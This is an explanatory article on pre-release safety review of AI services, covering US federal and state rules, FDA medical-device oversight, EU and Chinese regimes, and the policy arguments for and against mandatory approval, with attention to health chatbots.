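# Safety review before release and access to beneficial AI services

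## What review before release is and which AI services it covers

Pre-deployment review is any examination of an AI system's safety, by a government or another outside party, before the developer releases the system to the public. Most AI products never go through one. In the United States, the products that must are largely those their makers present as medical. A company that wants to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude needs no permission, although millions of people discuss depression with one. Both products may run on the same model and give the same answer to the same question.

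Wider review would catch some harmful products but also keep some useful ones from people who need them. A reviewer can err by approving a harmful product (wrongful approval) or by holding back a beneficial one (wrongful delay). Both errors are hard to notice in medical advice because it is what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Someone whose headache fades after a chatbot recommends rest does not learn whether the advice was sound or the headache would have faded anyway.

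### Forms of review

Officials and journalists use "review", "vetting" and "testing" for arrangements that bind developers to very different degrees. These arrangements differ in who does the testing, whether the developer may refuse, and whether the tester can stop the release.

In an approval regime, a company may not sell a product until an authority has examined the evidence and agreed. The company usually runs the tests and the authority judges the results. In voluntary testing, a government or outside body tests the product, but the developer may decline, and the testing gives nobody legal power to block release. Private assurance covers audits, certificates, ratings and insurance conditions that non-government bodies supply to show that a product is safe. Provisional release makes a product available to a limited group of users, or puts it on the market under conditions, while someone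 gathers the evidence for a final decision. The FDA is trying roughly this approach with some digital health products in a pilot named TEMPO.

Real proposals mix these features. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one plan for governing advanced AI, describes a government evaluation before release that is mandatory but falls short of approval, because the evaluator cannot block the product. If the evaluator has not finished by a deadline, the developer can go ahead. The institute observes that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep up.

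The main arrangements that governments had enacted or set up by December 2026 compare like this:

| Arrangement | Who examines the system | May the developer refuse? | Can the examiner block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorization of medical devices | FDA staff, from the maker's evidence | No | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14409, for the most capable models | Federal agencies | Yes | Not under the order |
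| California, New York and Illinois laws on the most capable models | The developer; in Illinois also a yearly auditor from 2028 | No duty to admit outside testers before release | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer | Not the developer's own tests | No advance approval |
| EU medical device rules | A designated certification company, for most diagnostic and treatment software | No | Yes |
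| China's registration of public generative AI services | The developer or a hired tester, then the regulator | No | Yes |

### Frontier models and Executive Order 14409

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The federal government's interest in these models is mainly about hacking rather than health. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave access only to selected partners such as technology companies and banks. According to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026), plans for a federal directive followed that announcement. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

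One section of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text, sets out the procedure. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold for "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners with the defense of critical infrastructure in mind. Under a further clause, the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House also said,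 "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", in a social media post that O'Brien quotes.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model to themselves before everyone else gets it, so an ordinary user's total wait could be much longer than 30 days. It could also be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and the whole process is optional.

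The order nearly failed over the length of the window. Trump called off a signing on May 21, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The earlier draft would have had companies share models 14 to 90 days before release, according to New York Times reporting cited in Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the draft's period as 90 days, presumably the upper end of the same range, and found no other substantive difference between the two versions.

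The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework to put this into practice. A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete by the deadline, but the administration would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, beginning with which models it covers.

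Public knowledge of the framework comes from unnamed people who described it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, describes a framework that covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that clearly defines neither condition. Open models, whose files anyone can download and run, are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed that exemption with three people familiar with the policy. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opens them, and officials from several agencies would take part instead of a single office. The administration reportedly urged companies to submit models close to their release form, which makes sense for testing the product people will use but leaves little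 time to fix any problems the review finds.

Companies at the August meeting could read the document but could not scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published September 9, quotes an unnamed source who summed up the working definition of a covered model as "you know when you're making a new" one. Sources also told Axios that it was not settled how a company should approach the government or who would review its model.

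Under the order's terms, this testing is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is not voluntary in practice, pointing to the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market in June and to OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The argument has some force. Export controls rest on powers outside the order, so the order's rejection of licensing does not limit their use, and a company that has just watched a rival lose its customers may not feel free to decline testing. But the pressure the paper describes falls on a few firms at the top of the market, and it does not turn the framework into an approval regime with published standards, deadlines and appeals, which companies would, if anything, find easier to plan around.

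Other critics object to leaving the judgment to one agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes independent federally funded research centers as assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will miss risks if major developers stay out, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem.

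Government testing of AI models began before the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2024 and Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, CAISI focuses on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for publishing results.

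What these tests cover matters more than their legal status to someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain or suicidal thoughts. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 depends only on cyber capability. A model could complete the full 30-day review without any official checking whether it recommends a dangerous dose or responds well to a person in crisis, and a less capable model that gives poor medical answers would never enter the process. The order can still delay a health service, because the frontier model under review is often the same one that answers health questions.

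### The state frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), all three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, publish transparency reports on their models, and send state officials their risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. California's law requires developers to make the disclosures about a new model before or when they release it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for repeat violations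 in New York and Illinois.

None of the three states requires outside testing before release or lets a state agency hold a model back. Illinois comes closest, because from January 1, 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other two states requires. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass with a dangerous model. The developer sends the state a redacted report, and DLA Piper found no provision giving officials an explicit right to the full one.

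Supporters see this restraint as deliberate. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California is carrying out its law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed. In Ziosi's account, the law therefore makes companies produce evidence that later rules can be based on. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives a more political explanation, that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored what companies already did became law.

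California's statute also covers little ordinary health advice. It defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could do, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, in one of a few listed ways, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A chatbot that gave slightly wrong advice to a million people could do more harm in total but fall outside the definition, because the harm would be spread across many separate conversations.

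A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further. It would have the federal government license "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, which would put private auditing under public supervision. The draft has not become law.

### Medical products and the intended-use test

The FDA regulates software as a medical device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. Most cases therefore depend on intended use, which is broadly what the maker says the product is for. For example, three companies might advertise chatbots built on the same model, the first as a treatment for major depressive disorder, the second as a companion for everyday stress, and the third as an assistant for any task. Only the first chatbot is clearly a device,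 even if people use all three for the same problems.

FDA officials look for intent in labels, advertisements and company statements, and they may also consider the circumstances of a product's use, including uses the maker knows about. A disclaimer therefore helps a company but does not settle the question of intent. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot devoted to health questions, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which closely follows the statute's wording.

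A maker of software that counts as a medical device must satisfy the FDA before first selling it, unless the software is one of the low-risk types the agency exempts. At this premarket stage, the maker must show either that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale or, for a new kind of product, that the evidence supports its safety and effectiveness. Once the product is on sale, the maker has postmarket duties, such as reporting deaths and serious injuries.

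In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents that describe the limits of its device requirements. One says the agency does not intend to apply those requirements to general wellness products, which are low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to treat disease. A chatbot marketed to help people relax can qualify, but not one marketed to treat an anxiety disorder. The revision extended this policy to more wearable sensors, including some that estimate blood pressure, as long as their makers sell them for wellness and not for managing an illness.

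The other document covers clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient. In 2016 Congress removed some of this software from the definition of a device, on the condition, among others, that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Earlier guidance had counted software that offered a single recommendation as a device. In January the FDA announced enforcement discretion, a decision not to enforce a requirement that legally applies, for software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The change helps hospitals but does little for patients who ask on their own, because Congress excluded only software for professionals. A chatbot that diagnoses patients directly is not excluded. General-purpose chatbots stay outside the FDA's review because their makers do not claim that the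 chatbots diagnose anyone.

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. Agency staff asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would deliver therapy to adults with major depressive disorder, and how their advice would change if people could get it without a prescription. The panel advised on the evidence such a product would need and on monitoring after release. FDA staff reported at the time that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but no generative AI devices for mental health. Any later authorization should appear on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, although the agency does not claim the list is complete.

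In late 2025, the law provided an approval route for generative AI therapists, but no developer had gained approval through it. The reason may be slow review, weak evidence from developers, or the ease of selling nearly the same product as a wellness app, and we can't tell which from the number of approvals alone. The ease of selling a wellness app surely plays some part, since a wellness claim costs a company little and an FDA application costs a great deal. Several states have also begun to restrict AI therapy through separate laws, which further affects how companies choose between the two.

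On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices of every kind. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, covering risk, premarket evaluation, postmarket monitoring, filings about underlying models, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The discussion paper is not binding, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that it is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would fit the FDA's existing legal powers. The public could comment until October 19.

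Its scheme for judging risk, which Covington (2026) summarizes, uses two scales. The first is how strongly the software directs the user toward an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and the second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that explains what an antidepressant does would rate low on both. Software that tells a patient to stop taking one would rate high on both, and higher still if it could cancel the prescription. The scheme is a better guide to danger than a product's label because it is based on what the software does. But it would apply only to products that are already devices, so it would sort regulated chatbots more sensibly but would not affect unregulated ones.

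The FDA suggested what *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) calls a competency-based approach to premarket evaluation. The approach responds to the difficulty of testing chatbots. A program that reads X-rays gives one of a few answers, which testers can compare with the correct ones. But a chatbot can respond differently to every phrasing of a question, over a conversation of any length, so no list of test questions comes close to covering everything it might say.

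The FDA also asked about master files for foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. The supplier of such a model could file information about it with the agency, which reviewers could then use when they assess a device built on the model. That might spare reviewers and small companies some repeated work. Filing would not mean the model was approved for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

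### The European Union and China

The European Union's medical device regulation, like the American statute, separates medical products from general ones by the purpose that the manufacturer states. Most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body before sale. Notified bodies are mostly private companies designated by governments, so private reviewers can already keep a product off the European market. The AI Act adds duties for AI in such devices, including some on data quality and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

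General-purpose models face lighter rules. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents to regulators. Developers run or commission the tests themselves and don't need any authority's approval before release. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, including by restricting or withdrawing a model.

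China reviews general-purpose chatbots themselves. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, it registers before launching the service. A technical standard first issued in 2024 tells companies how to prepare. It lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Much of the list concerns political content, discrimination and commercial or privacy violations. It also includes inaccurate and unreliable answers in services that need higher security. The standard gives medical information and psychological counseling as examples of such services.

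## The case for mandatory review before release

China's regulator can stop a chatbot from launching, and many of its checks are political. Supporters of mandatory review in the United States and Britain want their own governments to have a similar power but use it for safety. They argue that users cannot judge the advice they get, that developers do not pay for all the harm they cause, and that competition pushes companies to test too little. They also argue that the power to refuse a product makes companies produce evidence that would not otherwise exist.

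### What supporters ask for

In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls urging the Senate in 2023 to adopt testing for models deployed at large scale. He wanted the testing to be independent and ideally mandatory, perhaps weighing costs and benefits as the FDA does. *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, a Financial Times piece on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, makes a narrower proposal. It would have governments require tests of the largest models, mainly because of national security risks, so it would not cover a small model sold as a therapist.

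In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a proposal by Stein and Dunlop for licensing modeled on the FDA's. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites it for the point that regulators may need to approve the activities of deployers as well as developers. Deployers, such as the companies behind many therapy apps, offer products built on someone else's model.

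In *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton calls for mandatory vetting of frontier models and argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess them systematically. If vetting became mandatory without more funding, models would presumably have to wait for review.

The boldest version came from Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council. On May 6, 2026, he said the administration was studying an order under which models that might create security weaknesses would be released only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, this is stricter than the FDA's own standard, because the agency approves chemotherapy drugs it knows are toxic when it judges that they do more good than harm.

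The White House soon backed away. According to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down Hassett's comments within the administration. The draft order that leaked in May already contained the clause against mandatory licensing. When Trump signed the final version in June, the presidential adviser David Sacks pointed to that clause to answer fears of an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Görgen, who favors public accountability for these reviews, objected to the comparison because the FDA takes public comments on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be challenged in court, whereas the NSA would test models in secret.

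Clinicians' groups have focused on medical products. In comments on the FDA's discussion paper, they asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) wants risk-based oversight, which is a smaller request than approval for every health chatbot. In April, it had already called on Congress to act on chatbots that give mental health advice (Bossetta 2026, *AMA Says Congress Must Act To Ensure Safety Of AI Chatbots*). Doctors have an interest in the outcome, since any liability that falls on developers may not fall on them, but they are surely right that a family doctor cannot test a language model.

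The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts part of this case. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports the FDA's aim of ensuring that these devices are safe and effective, but warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools.

### Users cannot judge the advice

Patients who can tell good medical advice from bad have less need for it. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care doctors, that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy. Many users are also young. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office, which does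 research for Congress.

Users may not know whether anyone has reviewed the product. The FDA advisory committee was concerned that people confuse regulated mental health devices with general wellness products, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

But people also take health advice from relatives, websites and social media, and no agency approves any of those. If users lack information, a label or certificate could supply it and still leave them the choice. Supporters of mandatory review can answer that some users need protection and not just information, because a 13-year-old or a person in crisis is unlikely to look for a certificate, and a chatbot's fluent, personal answers invite more trust than a web page does. Even so, users' ignorance shows only that someone competent should check these products, not that the government should do it or that it has to happen before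 release.

### Harm that developers do not pay for

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if they have never used the model, and the developer may pay them nothing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) concludes that private companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentives to manage such risks to national security.

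Bad health advice mostly harms the person who asked for it. That person is a customer, so the developer has some reason to care, though it would have more if customers could recognize bad advice. Bad advice can also harm other people, for example when a chatbot tells someone with an infectious disease that it is safe to go to work.

Courts could make developers pay for the damage their systems cause, which would give them a reason to test even without an approval regime. Liability works poorly when nobody can prove that a particular answer caused a particular death, or when the damage exceeds the company's assets. Carpenter and Ezell add that many industries have both approval and liability, so choosing one does not rule out the other.

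A harder objection is that developers do not collect all the benefits either. A free chatbot that persuades someone with chest pain to call an ambulance may save a life and earn its developer nothing. The developer could therefore be too cautious and make the chatbot refuse questions it would answer well. The argument for outside review is strong for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the uncompensated harm could be enormous. For ordinary health advice, we can't tell from the externality alone whether companies release too much or too little.

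### Scale and permanence

If a chatbot answers 10 million health questions a day and one in 10,000 answers is dangerous, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. A careless doctor can harm only a limited number of patients, and a second doctor may catch the mistake, but people who ask the same model again may get the same mistake.

However, a developer can also correct a chatbot on its own servers for everyone at once, while a drug company cannot correct pills that patients have already taken. Fast correction helps only after someone notices the problem, which may take a long time with medical advice. Scale also multiplies the benefits, so delaying a good service by a month withholds it from the same millions of people.

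The risk of permanent harm is a separate reason for caution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, warns that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and "potentially irreversible harms". It notes that experts disagree about how likely these harms are, and it does not endorse any particular bill.

One argument for mandatory review is that a government can later release a safe model it has held back, but cannot recover the copies once a developer publishes the files of a dangerous one. Because only the first mistake can be reversed, the argument goes, it makes sense to wait for more information, even if waiting has some drawbacks.

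But delay can also do permanent harm. If a good crisis chatbot spends six months in review, someone who would have used it may die in the meantime. So the argument for mandatory review is much stronger for downloadable models with dangerous capabilities than for health services that a developer can change quickly. Yet the White House framework reportedly exempts open models, which nobody can recall after release.

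### Pressure from competitors

An objection raised in Tech Policy Press is that the companies racing to release products also decide whether those products are safe. A company that tests for two more months may lose customers to a rival that does not. Both companies might prefer longer tests, yet neither wants to be the only one to run them. A rule that binds both removes the disadvantage of testing longer.

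Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies that would test models developers volunteer up to 30 days before release. Another article in Tech Policy Press criticizes the plan because it "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". The plan would also leave the competitive problem partly unsolved, because a company in a hurry could decline to submit its model.

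Foreign competition complicates the case for a binding rule. Trump cited the race with China when he postponed the executive order, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that strict rules may drive development to more lenient countries. Still, a country can require foreign companies to pass the same review before they sell to its residents, as it does with drugs. That would keep an untested Chinese rival from undercutting an American health company at home. It would do much less about models that anyone can download, or about a race for military advantage.

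Weaker rules do not always displace strict ones. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European countries long had weaker drug approval rules than the United States and later moved toward the American approach.

### How the power to refuse produces evidence

Carpenter and Ezell, who are at Harvard, argue that an approval regime not only keeps bad products off the market but also changes what companies do long before they apply for approval. An example with invented numbers shows how.

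Suppose a company can earn $50 million from a new AI health service, and that these earnings equal the service's total benefit to society. There is a 10 percent chance that the service has a defect that would do $300 million of harm. The company would have to pay only $100 million of that. A $10 million test would certainly reveal the defect.

If the company skips the test, it can expect to make $40 million, which is its $50 million in earnings minus $10 million for the 10 percent chance of paying $100 million. If it runs the test and drops the service when the test finds a defect, it can expect $35 million, so it skips the test. For society, though, testing is worth $35 million, compared with $20 million for not testing.

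An approval regime prevents the company from selling an untested service. The company can either run the test and expect $35 million or earn nothing, so it runs the test, which produces evidence even if the regulator never refuses anything. Full liability would have the same effect here, since a company that had to pay all $300 million would expect only $20 million from skipping the test.

The same example shows how mandatory review can do damage. If the test cost $40 million, counting the time lost, the company would still run it, because an expected $5 million is better than nothing. Society would get $5 million instead of the $20 million it could have had if the company had released the service untested. Drug regulators face this problem too, since patients can die when a good drug is delayed.

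Carpenter and Ezell describe two further effects. A regulator that needs particular results to make its decision can also dictate how companies obtain them, which makes the evidence more reliable. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers release new models every few months, which should make them at least as dependent on a reviewer's trust.

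Companies seem to produce less evidence once they have permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised further studies after approval. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. Some of the studies may have needed more time, but a company whose drug is already on sale has less reason to hurry.

### Where approval fits badly

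Carpenter and Ezell do not actually recommend an approval regime for AI. Their paper makes four claims:

1. FDA-style regulation consists, at its core, of mandatory testing linked to a veto over some or all of a company's research and development.
2. It depends on particular facts about the product, the companies, the risks and the regulator's ability to see and stop what companies do.
3. Frontier AI does not fit some of those conditions.
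4. Governments would need to experiment and learn from lighter rules to overcome some of the problems.

The comparison behind the second and third claims looks roughly like this:

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A well-defined product | A particular molecule | A model that developers, deployers and others can modify, which may change its risks |
| Identifiable companies | Known sponsors that apply for approval | A few well-known developers, but possibly many deployers |
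| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, and data from many patients | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Trials that companies must register with the FDA | Internal tests that companies may not document or share |
| Enforceable limits | Doctors, insurers and police who help keep out unapproved products | Models that people may develop unannounced, steal or build abroad |

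Some of these differences weaken the idea of review at the point of release. A failed drug is harmless on a shelf, but thieves could steal a dangerous model before its developer applies for approval. Tests also tend to cover the dangers people have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

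But their paper is about catastrophic risks, and health products fit the conditions better. Clinicians can list in advance most of the harms that a chatbot for treating depression might cause, such as encouraging self-harm or failing to recognize an emergency. Researchers can also run a trial comparing patients who use the chatbot with patients who don't. So the paper's doubts about measuring risk are a weaker objection to reviewing an AI therapist than to reviewing a frontier model for catastrophic risk.

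Carpenter and Ezell address the fourth claim through the FDA's history. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. Premarket review began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became a requirement in 1962. Governments could build up AI review in the same way, beginning with reporting and shared tests. The weakness of this plan, as they acknowledge, is that a catastrophe might happen before anyone has learned enough to prevent it.

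### Products with many uses that keep changing

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case for mandatory review because they have no single use to test, whereas the FDA can evaluate whether a drug works for a stated disease. A broader criticism, published in Fortune (2026), is that such rules assume regulators can determine a system's risk without observing it in actual use.

Supporters could have reviewers test a product's most important uses, whatever the developer says it is for. The research institute Data & Society reports in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that people regularly use language models as mental health tools. If millions of people ask a chatbot about medication or suicidal thoughts, a reviewer can test how it responds. Doctors also prescribe drugs for uses that the FDA has not approved, but a person using a chatbot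 alone has no trained professional to decide whether it is suitable.

This would leave most uses untested, and reviewers would have to decide what to do with a chatbot that fails. Blocking an excellent programming assistant because it handles suicidal users badly would protect those users, but programmers would lose a great deal. A reviewer could instead require the developer to fix those conversations or direct those users to human help, and allow everything else. The power to refuse release is more useful here if it can apply to part of a product.

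Mandatory review also has to deal with changes made after approval. Requiring new permission for every update will delay safety fixes along with everything else, but if updates never need permission, the model in use will soon not be the one that was approved. The FDA already offers a compromise for AI devices by letting makers get certain planned changes authorized in advance. This suits a therapy app whose maker wants to adjust its responses within known limits, but it is much less suitable for a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer may replace the entire underlying model within months, and the new model may fail in ways the old one did not.

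## The case for releasing first and correcting afterwards

A developer may replace a chatbot's model within months, and can often fix a particular bad answer within days. Opponents of mandatory review would rely on that speed. They would let companies release AI services without permission, then watch for harm, correct or withdraw the services that cause it, and let injured people sue. Most writers who defend this position work at free-market research groups. Several support voluntary testing but object to giving a government the power to refuse a product in advance.

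### The invisible graveyard

If a regulator approves a harmful product, the victims can be identified, and their families can tell reporters which agency approved it. Delaying a good product also leads to deaths, but almost nobody can say which people would have lived if it had been released sooner. Critics of the FDA call these uncounted deaths the "invisible graveyard".

Incentives can make even an honest and competent official too cautious, because approving a harmful service is much more likely to end a career than refusing a beneficial one. A crisis chatbot might, for example, prevent 100 suicides a year and contribute to 10. Approving it would save a net 90 lives a year, but the 10 deaths would leave transcripts and lawsuits. If the official refused it, the 100 deaths it would have prevented would look like any other suicides. An official who fears one visible death as much as 20 invisible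 ones would weigh the harm at 200 and the benefit at 100, and refuse.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute apply this argument to AI in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay in their newsletter, Getting Out of Control. Their main example is beta blockers, a class of drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease. They say that European patients could get one of these drugs, propranolol, three years before the FDA first approved it in 1968, and that the agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina, a type of chest pain, until 1978. They cite expert estimates that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year.

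The example shows that delay can kill, but not why the FDA was slow. The cause could have been fear of blame, limited evidence or a small staff. Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* describes the incentive more directly. In its account, a government creates a review process after something terrible happens, and when something terrible happens again, everyone decides that the review was not strict enough. A product that arrives late rarely causes the same outcry.

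Delay does sometimes provoke public protest. Chilson and Thierer themselves recall that in 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS treatments. Those patients knew what they were waiting for, but people who would benefit from next year's chatbot do not. The bias toward caution is therefore probably stronger for new services than for existing ones, whose users would notice if a regulator took them away.

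A bigger problem for the argument is that bad medical advice also leaves invisible victims. If a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is indigestion and he dies that night, his death will look like any other fatal heart attack unless somebody reads the conversation on his phone. Officials who review chatbots may therefore have less to fear from a mistaken approval than officials who review drugs. This also weakens the case for releasing first, because harms can't be corrected until somebody notices them.

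Even where the bias exists, a government could try to offset it without giving up review. Chilson and Thierer say any safety evaluation must count the benefits lost to delay, such as lives that faster diagnosis would save. Congress could require a reviewer to publish an estimate of those losses with each decision. Newspapers would still blame officials for visible deaths, but the officials could cite the estimate in their defense.

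### Reviews that outlast the product

Chilson and Thierer compare the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with AI models that "often come and go in just 10-15 months". The comparison is unfair, since the drug figure starts at discovery and includes years of laboratory work and trials. But even a much shorter review could use up a large part of a model's useful life. In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, written for the R Street Institute in 2023, the two warned that many audits of AI systems would be obsolete before they were finished.

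Suppose a developer finishes a better model every six months and each review takes six months. Even if the agency starts each review immediately, the public is always one generation behind, and a backlog would put it further behind. If the old model gets 4 percent of medication questions wrong and the new one 2 percent, users get twice as many wrong answers during the review as they would with the new model.

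While a release is delayed, the developer also has a model that outsiders cannot examine. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in remarks carried by the advocacy group Encode, said that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use their models internally. In Toner's view, barriers to release would not address those risks and would keep independent experts from getting access for longer.

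These arguments are stronger against slow review than against review itself. A 30-day test takes up a small part of a model's life. Reviewers can also reuse their tests, such as a set of 1,000 test conversations about suicide, on the next version.

### Compliance costs and large firms

Much of the cost of a review does not depend on how many users a company has. If an application costs $2 million, a company with 100 million users pays 2 cents per user, and a company with 10,000 users pays $200 per user.

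In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons does not doubt that Altman's concern about safety is sincere, but says economists were less surprised than most when an established company asked for a barrier to new ones. Licensing could also make the surviving products more alike, since every company would have to meet the same requirements. Chilson and Thierer also warn of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The largest developers would help design the rules and could make them expensive for rivals to follow.

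Training a frontier model already costs so much that a safety review would keep few more competitors out of that market. A review would be a heavier burden for a small company that builds a therapy app on someone else's model. A government could charge such a company lower fees or let it reuse evidence from the model's supplier, as the FDA's idea of master files would allow. Exempting small companies altogether would be harder to justify, because a user in crisis is in as much danger from a small company's chatbot as from a large company's.

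Large firms also have an advantage in lawsuits. A large developer can pay its lawyers for years and survive a verdict, while a startup may go bankrupt before trial. So replacing review with liability would change large firms' advantage but not remove it.

### One gate for many uses

A drug has a few intended uses, but a single AI model can translate medical records, match patients to clinical trials, flag rare diseases and find weaknesses in a hospital's computers. If a regulator holds back the model because it can find those weaknesses, patients lose the other three uses. Chilson and Thierer conclude that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for one disease, because it would slow work across the whole economy.

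Lyons doubts that a reviewer could certify such a product. Lyons argues that if developers with full access cannot predict their models' errors, a government certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security".

But a test can be useful without predicting everything a chatbot will do. It can show that the chatbot fails to recognize a common description of a heart attack, and a reviewer could then restrict that one function without blocking the rest.

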